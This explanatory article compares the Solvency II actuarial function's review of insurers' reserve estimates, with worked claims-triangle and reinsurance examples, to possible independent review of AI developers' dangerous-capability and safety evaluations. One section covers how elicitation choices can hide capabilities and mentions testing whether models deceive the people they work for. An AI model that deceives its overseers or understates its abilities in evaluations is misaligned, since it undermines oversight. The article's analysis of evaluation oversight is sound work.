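# The Solvency II actuarial function and independent technical review at AI developers

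## Insurance reserves, AI evaluations and the need for a technical check

The actuarial function is a team, or sometimes one person in a small company, that checks an insurer's estimates of what it owes its policyholders and reports on them to the board. Insurers in the European Union must have one under Solvency II, a body of insurance law that took full effect in 2016. The law exempts some insurers because they are very small or because of their legal status, close ties to public insurance systems or particular services.

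Developers of advanced AI models also make technical estimates about their own products. They test how a model behaves and what it can do, including things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and use the results to decide whether to release it. A legally required team inside the developer could review those tests much as the actuarial function reviews an insurer's figures. No published proposal seems to make exactly this comparison, but insurers have long experience of in-house checking, and some of its failures left a detailed public record.

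### An estimate as the largest debt

An insurer learns what a policy cost it only after selling it, whereas most sellers know roughly what a product cost them beforehand. If a policyholder pays a premium in January and injures a cyclist in June, the insurer may have to pay for the cyclist's care for thirty years. So whenever the insurer draws up its accounts, it owes sums that it can only estimate.

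The amount an insurer must hold against these obligations is called its technical provisions. In the third quarter of 2025, technical provisions made up 88% of the total liabilities of insurers in the European Economic Area, according to quarterly statistics from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which issues guidelines and reviews the work of national supervisors. About a third of these provisions relate to contracts whose value follows an investment fund or an index, where the policyholder bears the investment risk and the insurer has less to estimate. The rest, mostly for life insurance, depend on assumptions about matters such as how long people will live and what injuries will cost to treat.

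Article 76 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the law that created Solvency II, sets an insurer's technical provisions equal to the amount it would have to pay another insurer to take over its obligations immediately. Article 77, which appears in EIOPA's *Calculation of technical provisions*, divides that amount into a best estimate and a risk margin. The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of all future cash flows from the contracts, discounted at a risk-free interest rate. The risk margin is the extra amount the other insurer would want for taking on the uncertainty. Insurers calculate it as the cost of holding the capital that the other insurer would need until the last claim is paid.

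In an invented example, an insurer sells 20,000 motor policies at €500 each, collecting €10 million. By the end of the year it has spent €4 million on expenses and simple claims. It expects to pay all the remaining claims, which are for serious injuries, in two years' time. Its staff think these will most likely cost €4 million, may well cost €6 million, and have a one in ten chance of costing €10 million. The risk-free rate is 2%. A company taking over the claims would need €4 million of capital for two years, at a cost of 5% a year, so the risk margin is just under €0.4 million.

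| | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claims cost €4 million | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that they cost €6 million | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that they cost €10 million | 10% | 0% |
| Probability-weighted average | €5.2 million | €4.6 million |
| Best estimate (the average, discounted for two years) | €5.0 million | €4.4 million |
| Risk margin | €0.4 million | €0.4 million |
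| Technical provisions | €5.4 million | €4.8 million |
| Surplus left from the premiums | €0.6 million | €1.2 million |

The right-hand column excludes the €10 million outcome because somebody judged it too far-fetched. That one judgement, about an event that everyone agrees is unlikely, doubles the surplus. The table holds the risk margin constant, although it would probably fall a little as well.

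A lower estimate also makes the company look safer. Under a principle from recital 48 of the European Union directive, supervisors count most of the excess of an insurer's assets over its liabilities as capital of the highest quality. Tax aside, each euro cut from the estimate therefore adds a euro of capital. Published profits follow separate accounting rules but also rise when the estimate falls. The temptation to estimate low is greatest for an insurer in difficulty, because one whose capital stays below the legal minimum for three months must lose its licence, as EIOPA notes alongside its statistics. Managers of a struggling insurer therefore have a strong incentive to dismiss the €10 million outcome as far-fetched.

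The actual claims will not promptly expose them either. If the claims cost €4 million, the most likely result in either column, the revised estimate will look better. If they cost €10 million, both estimates will have fallen well short, and the managers can blame bad luck. A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether somebody chose the probabilities honestly. A pattern emerges over many years and many thousands of claims, but until then the only way to tell a sound estimate from a convenient one is to examine the data and method the staff used and their reasons for leaving something out.

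Underwriting and reinsurance also depend on this estimate. Underwriting means deciding which risks to accept, on what terms and at what price. Here it was the decision to insure these 20,000 drivers at €500 each. An underwriter who believes the revised column will think €500 is more than enough and may offer next year's customers a discount. Reinsurance is insurance that an insurer buys to pass on part of its own risk. Suppose a reinsurer offers to pay whatever the injury claims cost above €6 million. On the first estimate, that contract has a one in ten chance of paying €4 million, so it is worth about €0.4 million in expected recoveries. The insurer has to calculate this amount separately because the best estimate ignores reinsurance. On the revised estimate, the contract is worth nothing and the insurer has no reason to buy it. Deleting one line therefore leaves the insurer with too little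 set aside, too low a price and no reinsurance against the deleted outcome.

### Actuaries, the key functions and the three lines

Actuaries usually make such estimates and are usually the people best able to check them. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) describes a qualified actuary as a professional trained to evaluate what uncertain future events mean for finances today. Actuaries set premiums, estimate unpaid claims and advise on capital. National associations examine them, hold them to standards of conduct and can discipline them. In many countries, anyone may legally use the title of actuary, unlike that of doctor or lawyer.

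Solvency II relies on actuaries' skills without relying on them alone. The regime came fully into force on 1 January 2016, and BaFin's *Solvency II* (2016), a summary by the German supervisor, gives its aims as reducing the risk that an insurer becomes insolvent and harmonising supervision across the single market. Much of it concerns how much capital an insurer must hold. But the drafters of the European Union directive accepted that capital cannot deal with every risk and that some call for rules on how a company governs itself. They therefore named four functions that every insurer's system of governance must include, and classed them as key functions:

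- risk management, which identifies and measures the company's risks and reports the important ones to the board;
- compliance, which watches over the company's observance of the law;
- internal audit, which examines whether the company's controls work, including those that the other functions operate;
- the actuarial function.

The directive lets insurers staff a "function" with employees or hand it to outside experts, so it need not be a department. Smaller and simpler companies may give one person more than one function, but internal audit must stay separate. EIOPA's *Guidelines on system of governance* describe the purpose of the actuarial function as providing "a measure of quality assurance through expert technical actuarial advice".

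Insurers and supervisors commonly arrange these roles according to the three lines model, which companies in many industries use to divide responsibility for risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) reissued the model in July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) sets out the current version. The first line is the managers and staff who take risks and run the controls in their daily work, including an insurer's underwriters. The second line is made up of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first, at enough distance to notice what it has missed. The third line is internal audit, which takes no management decisions and reports to the board. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) reserve the word "independent" for internal audit when describing its place in the model.

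According to the International Actuarial Association, or IAA (2023), the actuarial function belongs to the second line, or at least supervisors concentrate on that part of its work. Individual actuaries work in all three lines. An insurer may employ dozens to price policies and estimate claims, but the actuarial function in the legal sense is the much smaller group responsible for checking. The line between calculating and checking is still blurred, because Article 48 of the directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Actuarial function* (2021), requires the function to coordinate the same calculation whose methods and data it must assess. The IAA also sees a benefit for the state, because a supervisor who can trust a company's internal oversight has less need to intrude.

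An amended Solvency II applies from 30 January 2027. Among other changes, it will reduce the risk margin on long-term liabilities (EIOPA, 2026). EIOPA has also consulted on deleting around 83 of 294 guidelines, including some on governance. It considers that the revised law makes them redundant or that insurers already follow them as a matter of course (Hadjistyllis, 2026, *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*).

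### What AI evaluations measure and decide

An evaluation of an AI model is a test, or more often a large collection of tests, that the developer runs before releasing the model and sometimes afterwards. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and the ones that matter here look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or talking a novice through making a pathogen. Safety evaluations measure either how a model behaves, for instance whether it deceives the people it works for, or how well the safeguards around it hold when testers try to get past them.

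An evaluation produces a score, such as 9 tasks solved out of 40. Nobody need doubt the score, but the developer wants to know what the model would let a determined person do with time and money to spend. Inferring this from the score takes a good deal of judgement. The testers have to choose tasks that resemble the real danger and decide what counts as solving them. They also choose the prompts, the tools, any additional training and the number of attempts. These choices are together called elicitation, because the aim is to bring out the model's full ability.

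The number of attempts alone can determine the result of an evaluation. If a model succeeds at a hacking task one time in ten, it will probably fail when tested once. With ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with fifty it is above 99%. One team could truthfully report that the model failed the task and another that it succeeded. Which report describes the danger depends on whether an attacker could keep trying after 49 failures, which the test doesn't measure.

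The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and, if so, which safeguards to apply. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter out dangerous answers, restrict some features to vetted customers, or protect the model more closely against theft. These safeguards cost money, and some annoy paying customers. A low score on a dangerous capability therefore lets a company release sooner and spend less, just as a low estimate of claims lets an insurer report better results for the year. Even an honest team with a launch date may not get round to a second round of tests with better tools if the first gives a reassuring result.

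### The likeness, and where it fails

Insurers and AI developers both produce uncertain technical estimates of their own risk, gain if those estimates are low, and present them to directors who cannot fully check them. Under EIOPA's governance guidelines, an insurer's board should collectively know something of financial and actuarial analysis, and should ask for information and challenge it. A capable director might well ask why the €10 million outcome has disappeared, but cannot go through the claims files and rebuild the calculation to check the answer. A director of an AI company who reads that a model scored below the threshold for concern is in the same position. Both directors need someone who has the skill to redo the work and can report the result without going through the people who did it the first time.

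The most obvious difference is that insurance claims eventually get paid. Two years on, the insurer in the example will know what its injury claims cost, and anybody with access to the figures can see how far off the original estimate was. An estimate of a model's dangerous capabilities may never be tested this way. Perhaps nobody tries to misuse the model, or somebody does and keeps quiet about it, or the safeguards stop the attempt and nobody learns what the model would have done without them. A disaster would prove that an estimate was too low, but a year without one proves very little, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Users do sometimes get more out of a model than its developer managed to, but this evidence can only correct the estimate upwards, and only for abilities that people look for and talk about.

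This weakens the comparison but doesn't invalidate it. For long-term business such as annuities, an insurer may also wait decades to learn whether its estimate was right, and until then its reviewers have to judge the method on its merits. But they can compare each year's deaths and payments with what the estimate predicted. Reviewers at an AI developer would have much less evidence of this kind, so more would depend on their skill, their access to the tests and their freedom to report bad news. Insurers have tried several ways to secure those things, and some of them failed badly. What makes a technical check work when the company being checked employs, or at least pays, the reviewer?

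## The review of technical provisions and data under Solvency II

Article 48(1) of the Solvency II directive, which EIOPA reproduces in its online rulebook, lists six duties of the actuarial function that directly concern technical provisions, each in only a line or two. The function must coordinate the calculation, ensure that the methods, models and assumptions are appropriate, assess the data, compare best estimates with experience, tell the board how reliable and adequate the result is, and oversee the calculation where the data are too poor for the usual methods.

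Article 272 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35 sets out the detailed requirements. The European Commission adopted the regulation under the Solvency II directive, and it binds insurers directly. The version EIOPA publishes is dated July 2024. EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) contains guidelines, which are not legally binding. However, each national supervisor must tell EIOPA within two months whether it will comply and give reasons if it won't. A supervisor that agrees to comply must ensure that its insurers do too.

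The Actuarial Association of Europe's *European Standard of Actuarial Practice 2* (ESAP2, 2021) is a model standard for the actuarial function's report, written for national actuarial bodies to adopt. It binds an actuary only if the body that sets the actuary's standards requires it, or if the actuary claims to have followed it. Actuaries have to follow a rule that uses "must" unless it conflicts with the law or a professional code. They may depart from a rule that uses "should" if following it would mislead readers or give an inappropriate result, as long as they disclose the departure and the reason.

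| Task | Directive, Article 48(1) | Delegated Regulation, Article 272 | EIOPA guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the calculation | (a) | (1) | 47 |
| Test methods and assumptions | (b) | (2) | 47 |
| Judge data and IT systems | (c) | (1)(c) and (3) | 48 |
| Oversee estimates where data are poor | (f) | (1)(d) | none |
| Compare best estimates with experience | (d) | (4) | 49 |
| Inform the board | (e) | (5) and (8) | 49 |

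### A triangle of claims

A hypothetical example, which ignores discounting and the risk margin, shows what these tasks involve. A motor insurer that opened in 2023 is drawing up its accounts at the end of 2025. The table gives the total claims, in millions of euros, that customers had reported by the end of the first, second and third years, counting the accident year as the first.

| Year of the accidents | First year | Second year | Third year |
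|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| 2024 | 60 | 96 | |
| 2025 | 70 | | |

The figures grow along each row because some customers report late. The insurer assumes that every claim has arrived by the end of the third year, so it knows the full cost of the 2023 accidents and has to estimate the rest.

The chain ladder method estimates future claims by assuming that claims for later years will grow as those for earlier years did. In their second year, claims for 2023 and 2024 together grew from 110 to 176, a factor of 1.6. In their third year, claims for 2023 grew from 80 to 100, a factor of 1.25. Actuaries call these numbers development factors.

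The 2024 accidents have one year of growth left, so their estimated final cost is 96 × 1.25 = 120. The 2025 accidents have two years left, so theirs is 70 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 140. The total is 260. Customers have reported 166 of this, and the insurer estimates that the remaining 94 will come from claims it has not yet heard about. The insurer also owes any part of the 166 it has not yet paid.

Most of the actuarial function's work is assessing whether these were the right numbers to multiply. The arithmetic takes five minutes, and anyone can check it.

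### Coordinating the calculation

Article 272(1) lists eight tasks that the actuarial function must carry out as part of coordinating the calculation of technical provisions. These include assessing whether the provisions are sufficient, ensuring that their calculation follows the directive's valuation rules, and assessing how uncertain the estimates are. Six of the eight tasks include the word "ensure", which makes the function answerable for the outcome, while "assess" only requires it to form a view.

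Neither Article 48 nor Article 272 gives the actuarial function any power to change the figure for technical provisions. EIOPA said that under Guideline 47 the function identifies any inconsistency with the directive's rules and proposes corrections "as appropriate". The function has a legal duty to get the calculation right, but if others in the company disagree, it can do little except tell the board. Whether the same people may also calculate the figure depends on the rules about who must validate it.

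One of the eight tasks is to ensure that the staff have sorted the contracts into homogeneous risk groups, whose claims behave alike. Suppose that half of the first-year claims for 2023 and 2024 were for repairs, which customers report at once, and half were for injuries, which triple by the third year. Total claims then double, as in the table. In 2025 the insurer took on many more young drivers, and of the 70 reported so far, 20 is for repairs and 50 is for injuries. The repairs will stay at 20 and the injuries will grow to 150, so the 2025 accidents will cost 170, not the 140 obtained by doubling the total.

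The estimate is €30 million too low, even though every number in the triangle is correct and the method is standard. Checking the multiplication can't reveal this, so a reviewer has to ask what kinds of claim the totals contain and be able to get the answer from the claims department.

The function must also consider outside information, including financial market data and what is generally known about the risks. For example, an insurer that pays pensions for life could compare its assumptions with national life expectancy figures. The function must also ensure a proper assessment of options and guarantees, such as a customer's right to cash in a life policy early. The cost of such a right depends on how many customers use it and when. They are most likely to use it when it is worth most to them, which is usually when it costs the insurer most.

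The function has to compare the provisions with last year's and justify any material difference. Guideline 47 also requires it to explain the effect of changes in data, methods or assumptions. This helps guard against convenient revisions. Managers may have an argument for deleting a one in ten chance of a €10 million bill, but the actuarial function would have to give the reason for the deletion and separate its effect from that of ordinary business. The Actuarial Association of Europe also recommends that the report give the opening and closing technical provisions and comment on how the main movements affected the insurer's capital, which is where a board would notice them.

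### Methods and assumptions

Article 272(2) requires methods and assumptions to suit the insurer's particular lines of business and the way it manages them, given the available data. A generally sound method can therefore be wrong for a particular insurer.

Suppose the insurer opened a telephone claims line in 2025 and customers began to report sooner. Of the 96 reported for 2024, perhaps 8 would normally have arrived a year later. The comparable figure is 88, and the accidents will cost 88 × 1.25 = 110. The staff instead calculate 96 × 1.25 = 120, which counts the early claims and then adds an allowance for them to arrive again. This time the estimate is too high. Policyholders may not mind that, but the insurer could charge too much or buy reinsurance it doesn't need.

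The weakest number in the example is the factor of 1.25, which rests on a single year's growth. One bad winter in 2025 or one slow hospital could have produced it. If an actuary thought 1.35 was more realistic, the estimates would rise to 129.6 for 2024 and 151.2 for 2025, and the claims yet to be reported would rise from 94 to 114.8. Three rows of data are too few to establish which factor is right, so someone has to choose, perhaps with the help of figures from similar insurers.

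ESAP2 deals with such choices mainly by making the actuary disclose them. The Actuarial Association of Europe requires the report to describe how the function assessed the data and methods behind the assumptions. The report should also give the key assumptions and the function's view of any material judgement behind them, including judgements about:

- how policyholders will behave;
- what managers will do in future;
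- how much the insurer will recover from other companies;
- whether it has obligations that go beyond its contracts.

Assumptions about what managers would do need particular care. A life insurer might assume that it would cut discretionary bonuses in a bad year, which lowers today's estimate. Whether the board would really do so depends on how it would respond to complaints from customers and newspapers, as well as on the insurer's finances.

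The function can also test a judgement by using more than one method. If the insurer earned €200 million in premiums for 2025 and expected claims to be 75% of that, the 2025 accidents would cost €150 million, compared with €140 million from the triangle. Under ESAP2 the function should report a material difference like this and how the insurer has allowed for it. It should also identify any method outside usual market practice and quantify the effect of any material change of method. Otherwise an insurer could pick whichever method gave the lowest estimate each year, and each choice would look defensible on its own.

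### Data and computer systems

The calculation can magnify errors in the data. Suppose a clerk types 86 instead of 96 for the 2024 accidents. The estimate for 2024 falls from 120 to 107.5. The error also lowers the second-year factor from 1.6 to about 1.51, because the insurer calculates that factor from the 2023 and 2024 claims together. The estimate for 2025 therefore falls from 140 to about 132, even though the 2025 claims figure is unchanged. In total, the data error of 10 lowers the estimated cost by about 20, from 260 to about 239.5.

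The insurer calculates what it still owes by subtracting what it has paid from its estimate of total claims. If its payment records are right, underestimating total claims by 20 lowers its reported liabilities by 20 and raises its reported surplus by the same amount. A deliberate error of the same size would be no less damaging.

The directive requires the function to assess the sufficiency and quality of the data, and Article 272(1)(c) requires it to ensure that the insurer deals properly with any limitations in the data. Under Guideline 48 it must test internal and external data against the data quality standards in Solvency II and, where relevant, recommend better internal procedures. The Actuarial Association of Europe's ESAP2 says these limitations can include data that are out of date, unfit for the purpose or inconsistent from one year to the next, and a lack of records of individual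 policies and claims.

These rules let the actuarial function decide how closely to examine the data. Neither Article 272 nor Guideline 48 expressly requires it to check a sample of claims files against the totals. ESAP2 does require an overview of the controls on the data and an explanation of how the function became comfortable that the data are appropriate, accurate, reliable and complete. An actuary could meet this requirement by describing well-designed controls that other people operate. The function should also disclose any material reliance on others' work and how it satisfied itself that the work was reliable, so an attentive board could find out if nobody had looked at the files. The lack of an express requirement to check files matters most when somebody has deliberately manipulated the claims data.

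Article 272(3) extends the check to IT systems, which must adequately support the actuarial and statistical procedures. For instance, a claims system that overwrites last year's figures may handle payments well but make it impossible to build a claims triangle. ESAP2 calls for a report on the systems only if the function finds them inadequate. This keeps the report short, but if the report doesn't mention the systems, the board cannot tell how thoroughly the function tested them.

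Article 82 of the directive covers cases where the data are too poor for any reliable actuarial method, as they may be when an insurer starts covering a new kind of risk. The insurer then uses approximations, and the actuarial function must oversee the calculation and ensure that the approximations are the most appropriate available. The Actuarial Association of Europe adds that the function's report should describe the methods and assess the approximations. The law thus expressly requires oversight in the cases where the usual statistical tests are least useful and the figure depends most on judgement.

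### Comparing estimates with experience

At the end of 2025, the insurer in the example expects claims for 2024 to rise from 96 to 120 and claims for 2025 to rise from 70 to 112. It therefore expects customers to report new claims of 66 during 2026, excluding claims from accidents that happen that year. Suppose they report 76 instead.

Article 272(4) requires the function to compare observed values with the estimates behind the best estimate, and to draw conclusions about the data, assumptions and methods. The function must also review the quality of past best estimates and use what it learns to improve the current ones. Under Guideline 49, EIOPA expects the function to report any material deviation between observed values and estimates to the board, investigate the causes and, where applicable, propose changes to the assumptions and the model.

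The same extra 10 can lead to quite different estimates, depending on its cause. The insurer had expected another 28 of claims to arrive after 2026, all from the 2025 accidents.

| What the investigation finds | Claims still to come after 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers reported 2025 accidents sooner, and the final cost is unchanged | 18 |
| One large claim from 2024 arrived late, by chance | 28 |
| The 2025 accidents are costlier than expected and will grow by the usual 1.25 | 30.5 |
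| Claims from 2024 grew more than expected in their third year, and those from 2025 probably will too | 34.4 |

In the last row the staff have recalculated the third-year factor from both years' claims. It rises from 1.25 to about 1.31.

An insurer with 76 of new claims and no explanation might therefore need to raise or lower its estimate. The actuarial function has to find out which accidents the extra claims came from, whether they are numerous or just large, and whether the claims department has changed the way it works. With a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.25, the insurer would have expected 75.6 of new claims, close to the actual 76. This supports the higher factor, but one year's figures cannot rule out the other explanations.

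The comparison can also catch bad data, but a year late. If the clerk had typed 86 instead of 96, the insurer would have expected only about 57 of new claims in 2026. Suppose claims then developed exactly as the original factors predicted, and somebody entered the correct totals at the end of the year. The records would show 76 of new claims, including the 10 that the clerk left out. An investigation of the individual claims would find that this 10 was not new.

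Guideline 49 gives no threshold for a "material" deviation, so the actuarial function has to judge which deviations are material. A deviation of 10 seems hard to ignore, since it is 15% of what the insurer expected. The function can also attribute a deviation to chance. ESAP2 suggests separating deviations due to chance from those that cast doubt on the data, methods or assumptions, and the Actuarial Association of Europe says that the function should disclose any material judgement it makes in doing so.

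If an honest estimate were as likely to prove too high as too low, and each year's result were independent, estimates would be too low five years running only about 3% of the time. For serious injury claims the figure is probably even smaller, because an honest average allows for rare, very expensive cases and so should be a little too high in most years. An actuarial function that keeps its past comparisons can use such a run as evidence of bias, even if it could have explained away each year's low estimate separately.

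### Telling the board how uncertain the estimate is

A director who receives only the figure of €94 million cannot tell whether the true amount is likely to be €90 million or €130 million. Article 272(5) requires the information given to the board to include a reasoned analysis of the calculation's reliability and adequacy, and of the sources and degree of uncertainty in the estimate. A sensitivity analysis must support it, showing how much the technical provisions would change in response to each of the major risks behind the insurer's obligations. The function must also state and explain any concerns about whether the provisions are adequate.

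Changing the two development factors in the example gives a simple sensitivity analysis.

| Assumption | Claims not yet reported | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original factors, 1.6 and 1.25 | 94.0 | |
| Second-year factor of 1.7 | 102.8 | 8.8 |
| Third-year factor of 1.35 | 114.8 | 20.8 |
| Both changes | 124.3 | 30.3 |

Raising the third-year factor by 0.1 has more than twice the effect of raising the other factor by the same amount, because the third-year factor applies to the accidents of both 2024 and 2025. It also has the least evidence behind it. A board can see from the table which factor to question, even if no director could have built the triangle.

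One weakness of a sensitivity analysis is that somebody chooses how far to move each assumption. Had the staff tested a third-year factor of 1.27, the estimate would have risen by only 4.2 and looked stable. The table also doesn't show how likely each row is. The function can make up for this by explaining why it chose 1.35, and a sensible director would ask. The Actuarial Association of Europe's ESAP2 requires both a sensitivity analysis and a clear statement of the sources and degree of uncertainty, and it recommends using scenarios where they help. A scenario describes a concrete event, such as a court ruling that raises compensation for injuries, so the board can at least debate how likely it is.

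### The annual report

The actuarial function must send the board a written report at least once a year. Under Article 272(8), the report must document all the tasks the function has carried out and their results, clearly identify any deficiencies and recommend how to remedy them. Because the report must cover all tasks, not only those that found problems, a reader can in principle see which checks the function made and which it left out.

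ESAP2 calls for the actuarial function's report to include a summary of the major tasks. The Actuarial Association of Europe allows the function to split the report into parts and deliver them at different times. The report must identify who wrote it and anyone with overall responsibility for it, and it should disclose relevant conflicts of interest and how the insurer managed them. It must also clearly conclude whether the technical provisions are adequate and reliable, so a list of tests and results would not be enough.

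A useful report on the insurer in the triangle might conclude that 94 is a reasonable estimate but depends heavily on one year's experience, and would show the board the 114.8 alongside it. The report might also recommend that the claims department check its totals against the individual files every quarter, which would catch the clerk's 86. It might further recommend that the insurer obtain figures from other companies to test the third-year factor.

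Article 272 does not oblige the board to accept the actuarial function's recommendations. Under ESAP2, however, the next year's report should summarise whether the insurer has accepted each recommendation and, if so, how far it has got. A warning the board ignored should therefore appear again in writing, where the supervisor can read it. The board still doesn't have to act, but directors will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know.

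The function should also discuss its conclusions with management before it finishes the report. Managers can correct factual mistakes, and they may know about something like the telephone claims line that the figures would not show. But they can also try to talk the author out of an awkward finding before the board sees it. ESAP2 asks the function to seek the board's comments only after it has submitted the report.

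### EIOPA's plan to shorten its guidelines

Insurers complained about the guidelines from the start. During the consultation on the 2015 text, EIOPA's insurance stakeholder group warned that companies might treat them as checklists and lose sight of the principles. EIOPA replied that the guidelines mainly clarified points companies should be able to work out for themselves, and kept them as minimum expectations.

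Eleven years later, EIOPA decided that it no longer needed some of the guidelines. Its *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) covered 13 sets of guidelines, including the set on governance, in which Guidelines 46 to 51 deal with the actuarial function. Hadjistyllis expects the shortened versions to take effect at the same time as the amended Solvency II.

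It is less clear whether the proposal would delete the guidelines on the actuarial function. The consultation notice names only sets of guidelines, not individual ones, and the replies from the two main interested groups give only indirect evidence. In *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe objects to more than a dozen deletions by number, but its only remark on the governance set concerns Guideline 12, where a time limit for past offences no longer matches the directive. Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, complains only that some explanatory notes on governance are out of date in its *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026).

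Actuaries would probably have commented if EIOPA had proposed to abolish the guidelines on their own function. Their silence suggests either that EIOPA did not propose this or that they thought the law already covered what the guidelines said, but it does not show which.

EIOPA's later announcements do not include a final decision on the governance guidelines either. The consultation closed on 8 July 2026. A week later EIOPA published its final package for the reform, which revised the guidelines on valuing technical provisions to reflect the new risk margin but did not include those on governance. On 29 September, Inese's *Eiopa avanza en la reducción de cargas administrativas para el seguro*, an article in the Spanish trade press, reported that EIOPA had revised 25 sets of guidelines and shortened them by about a third, but did not list them.

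The duties in Articles 48 and 272 would remain even if EIOPA deleted all six guidelines. Insurance Europe doubts that deleting a guideline saves insurers much work if the legal requirement behind it remains. It also worries that companies, especially small or new ones, would have to work out for themselves what the law requires.

EIOPA would drop a guideline when the practice it describes is already routine. The Actuarial Association of Europe objects that the practice may be routine because the guideline exists, and could fade as staff leave and people forget where it came from. The argument is plausible, but the association gives no example of a practice that lapsed after a guideline was removed.

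Guideline 49 would probably be the greatest loss for the review of technical provisions. Article 272 already requires the function to compare estimates with experience, learn from the comparison and document the results in its annual report. But only the guideline expressly calls for the function to report a material deviation to the board, investigate its cause and, where applicable, propose changes. Without it, an actuary could record in an appendix that claims were 76 against an expected 66, and a supervisor asking why nobody had investigated would have to rely on the law's more general wording.

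## Opinions on underwriting and reinsurance, and the Euroins Romania case

An insurer can estimate its technical provisions well and still fail because it sold its policies too cheaply or bought the wrong reinsurance. Article 48(1) of the directive therefore also requires the actuarial function to give an opinion on the overall underwriting policy, which is the insurer's general rules for taking on business (point (g)), and on whether the reinsurance arrangements are adequate (point (h)). Article 272 sets the minimum content of the two opinions in paragraphs 6 and 7, and both opinions go into the annual report to the board.

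### Whether the premiums are enough

The underwriting opinion must include a conclusion on whether future premiums will cover future claims and expenses. In the version of Article 272 that EIOPA publishes, the actuarial function must also consider inflation, legal risk, sustainability risks, changes in the mix of customers, and discounts or surcharges based on a customer's claims history. Any of these can later make a premium inadequate, even if an actuary set it carefully.

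Suppose a motor insurer charges €500 a policy and expects to pay €390 in claims and €90 in expenses, which leaves €20. If inflation raises claims by 6%, they cost about €413 and the insurer loses about €3 on each policy. A court ruling that raises compensation for injuries could have the same effect immediately, and could also raise the cost of claims on policies sold in earlier years. Discounts reduce income. If 70% of customers earn 10% off for careful driving, the average premium falls to €465, which is €15 less than the original €480 of costs.

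The opinion must also cover anti-selection, the tendency of a portfolio to attract or keep higher-risk customers. Ignoring expenses, suppose that half of an insurer's customers are careful drivers who cost €300 a year in claims and half are riskier drivers who cost €600. The average is €450, so charging everyone €500 makes a profit. A competitor then learns to tell the two groups apart and offers the careful drivers a price of €400. If half of the careful drivers leave, the average cost of the remaining customers rises to €500 and the profit is gone. If all of them leave, the insurer loses €100 on every policy. Raising the price would only encourage the careful drivers to leave sooner.

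Reading the contracts one at a time would not reveal this problem, because they all have the same terms and price. The fault is in the rule that charges everyone €500, which is one reason the law requires an opinion on the overall underwriting policy. There is also a practical reason, which is that an actuarial function that had to approve every contract would become part of the underwriting department.

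Under Guideline 50, the function should consider how the underwriting policy, the reinsurance and the technical provisions affect one another. *Finnish Standard of Actuarial Practice 2* (2016), the Actuarial Society of Finland's version of the European model standard, specifies that the function's report should point out where the underwriting policy conflicts with the technical provisions, the reinsurance or the amount of risk the board is willing to take. For example, if the underwriters price their policies on expected claims of €390 and the staff who set the reserves expect €430 for the same customers, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

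Under the Finnish standard, the function should also explain how it reached its opinion and recommend ways to remedy any deficiencies. A board told only that its underwriting policy is unsuitable has no alternatives to compare it with. If the report shows that the insurer could restore its margin by either charging €20 more or refusing drivers under 21, the directors can weigh the lost sales against the risk.

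The board can also reject both suggestions. In its comments on the 2015 guidelines, EIOPA said the board is ultimately responsible for the company. The two opinions, like the function's other recommendations, are not binding. A board might reasonably choose to sell at a loss for two years to enter a new market, provided it knows about the loss and can afford it.

### Reinsurance in a bad year

Under Article 272(7), the reinsurance opinion must analyse the reinsurers' credit standing, the cover the insurer can expect under stress, and the calculation of the amounts it can recover. It must also consider the insurer's risk profile and underwriting policy, since existing reinsurance may no longer be suitable if the insurer's customers change.

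Suppose an insurer has bought €100 million of reinsurance cover for any one storm, above a retention of €50 million that it must pay first. If a storm costs it €200 million, the insurer pays the first €50 million, the reinsurers pay the next €100 million, and the insurer pays the last €50 million because the cover has run out. The insurer therefore bears €100 million of the loss. If the reinsurers responsible for 40% of the cover fail and pay nothing, it bears €140 million.

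| Cost of the storm | Insurer's share if all reinsurers pay | Insurer's share if 40% of the cover fails |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €50 million | €50 million |
| €100 million | €50 million | €70 million |
| €150 million | €50 million | €90 million |
| €200 million | €100 million | €140 million |
| €250 million | €150 million | €190 million |

An insurer with €120 million of spare capital would survive the €200 million storm only if its reinsurers paid, and would not survive the €250 million storm even if they did. It therefore needs to check its reinsurers' credit ratings and also know how likely a storm is to exhaust the cover.

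The figure for recoveries in the accounts does not show this danger. Suppose the reinsurers behind the 40% share have a 2% chance of failing together and paying nothing. After the €200 million storm, the insurer expects to lose 2% of €40 million, or €0.8 million, so it values its recoveries at €99.2 million. That figure is a correct average, but the insurer will receive either €100 million or €60 million. The 2% may also be too low after a large storm, when the same reinsurers owe money to many other insurers.

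The Finnish standard suggests testing how the reinsurance would respond to catastrophic claims, several risks occurring together, reinsurers defaulting and cover running out. The results should include the amounts recoverable and the effect on the insurer's capital. The Actuarial Society of Finland also wants the actuarial function to consider, where appropriate, what happens if the insurer cannot renew its cover or restore it after a claim. If the contract in the example covers only one storm a year, the insurer would have to pay the full cost of a second €100 million storm.

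### The withdrawal of Euroins Romania's licence

Euroins Romania sold compulsory motor liability insurance until a dispute over claims and reinsurance ended its business. Euroins Insurance Group, a Bulgarian company, owned 98.57% of the insurer. The holding company Eurohold owned most of the group, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a public development bank, held 9.9% of it.

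The Romanian supervisor, the ASF, sent Euroins Romania inspection reports in October 2022 and February 2023. A summary of its findings in Ziua Cargo (2023), a Romanian transport publication, lists eight serious breaches, the first of which includes overestimating income. The ASF also found that the company's recovery plan rested on unrealistic estimates and that its reports did not match its real situation. In November 2022, the ASF had already found faults in the technical reserves required by national rules, and incomplete and incorrect reporting of the lawsuits against the company.

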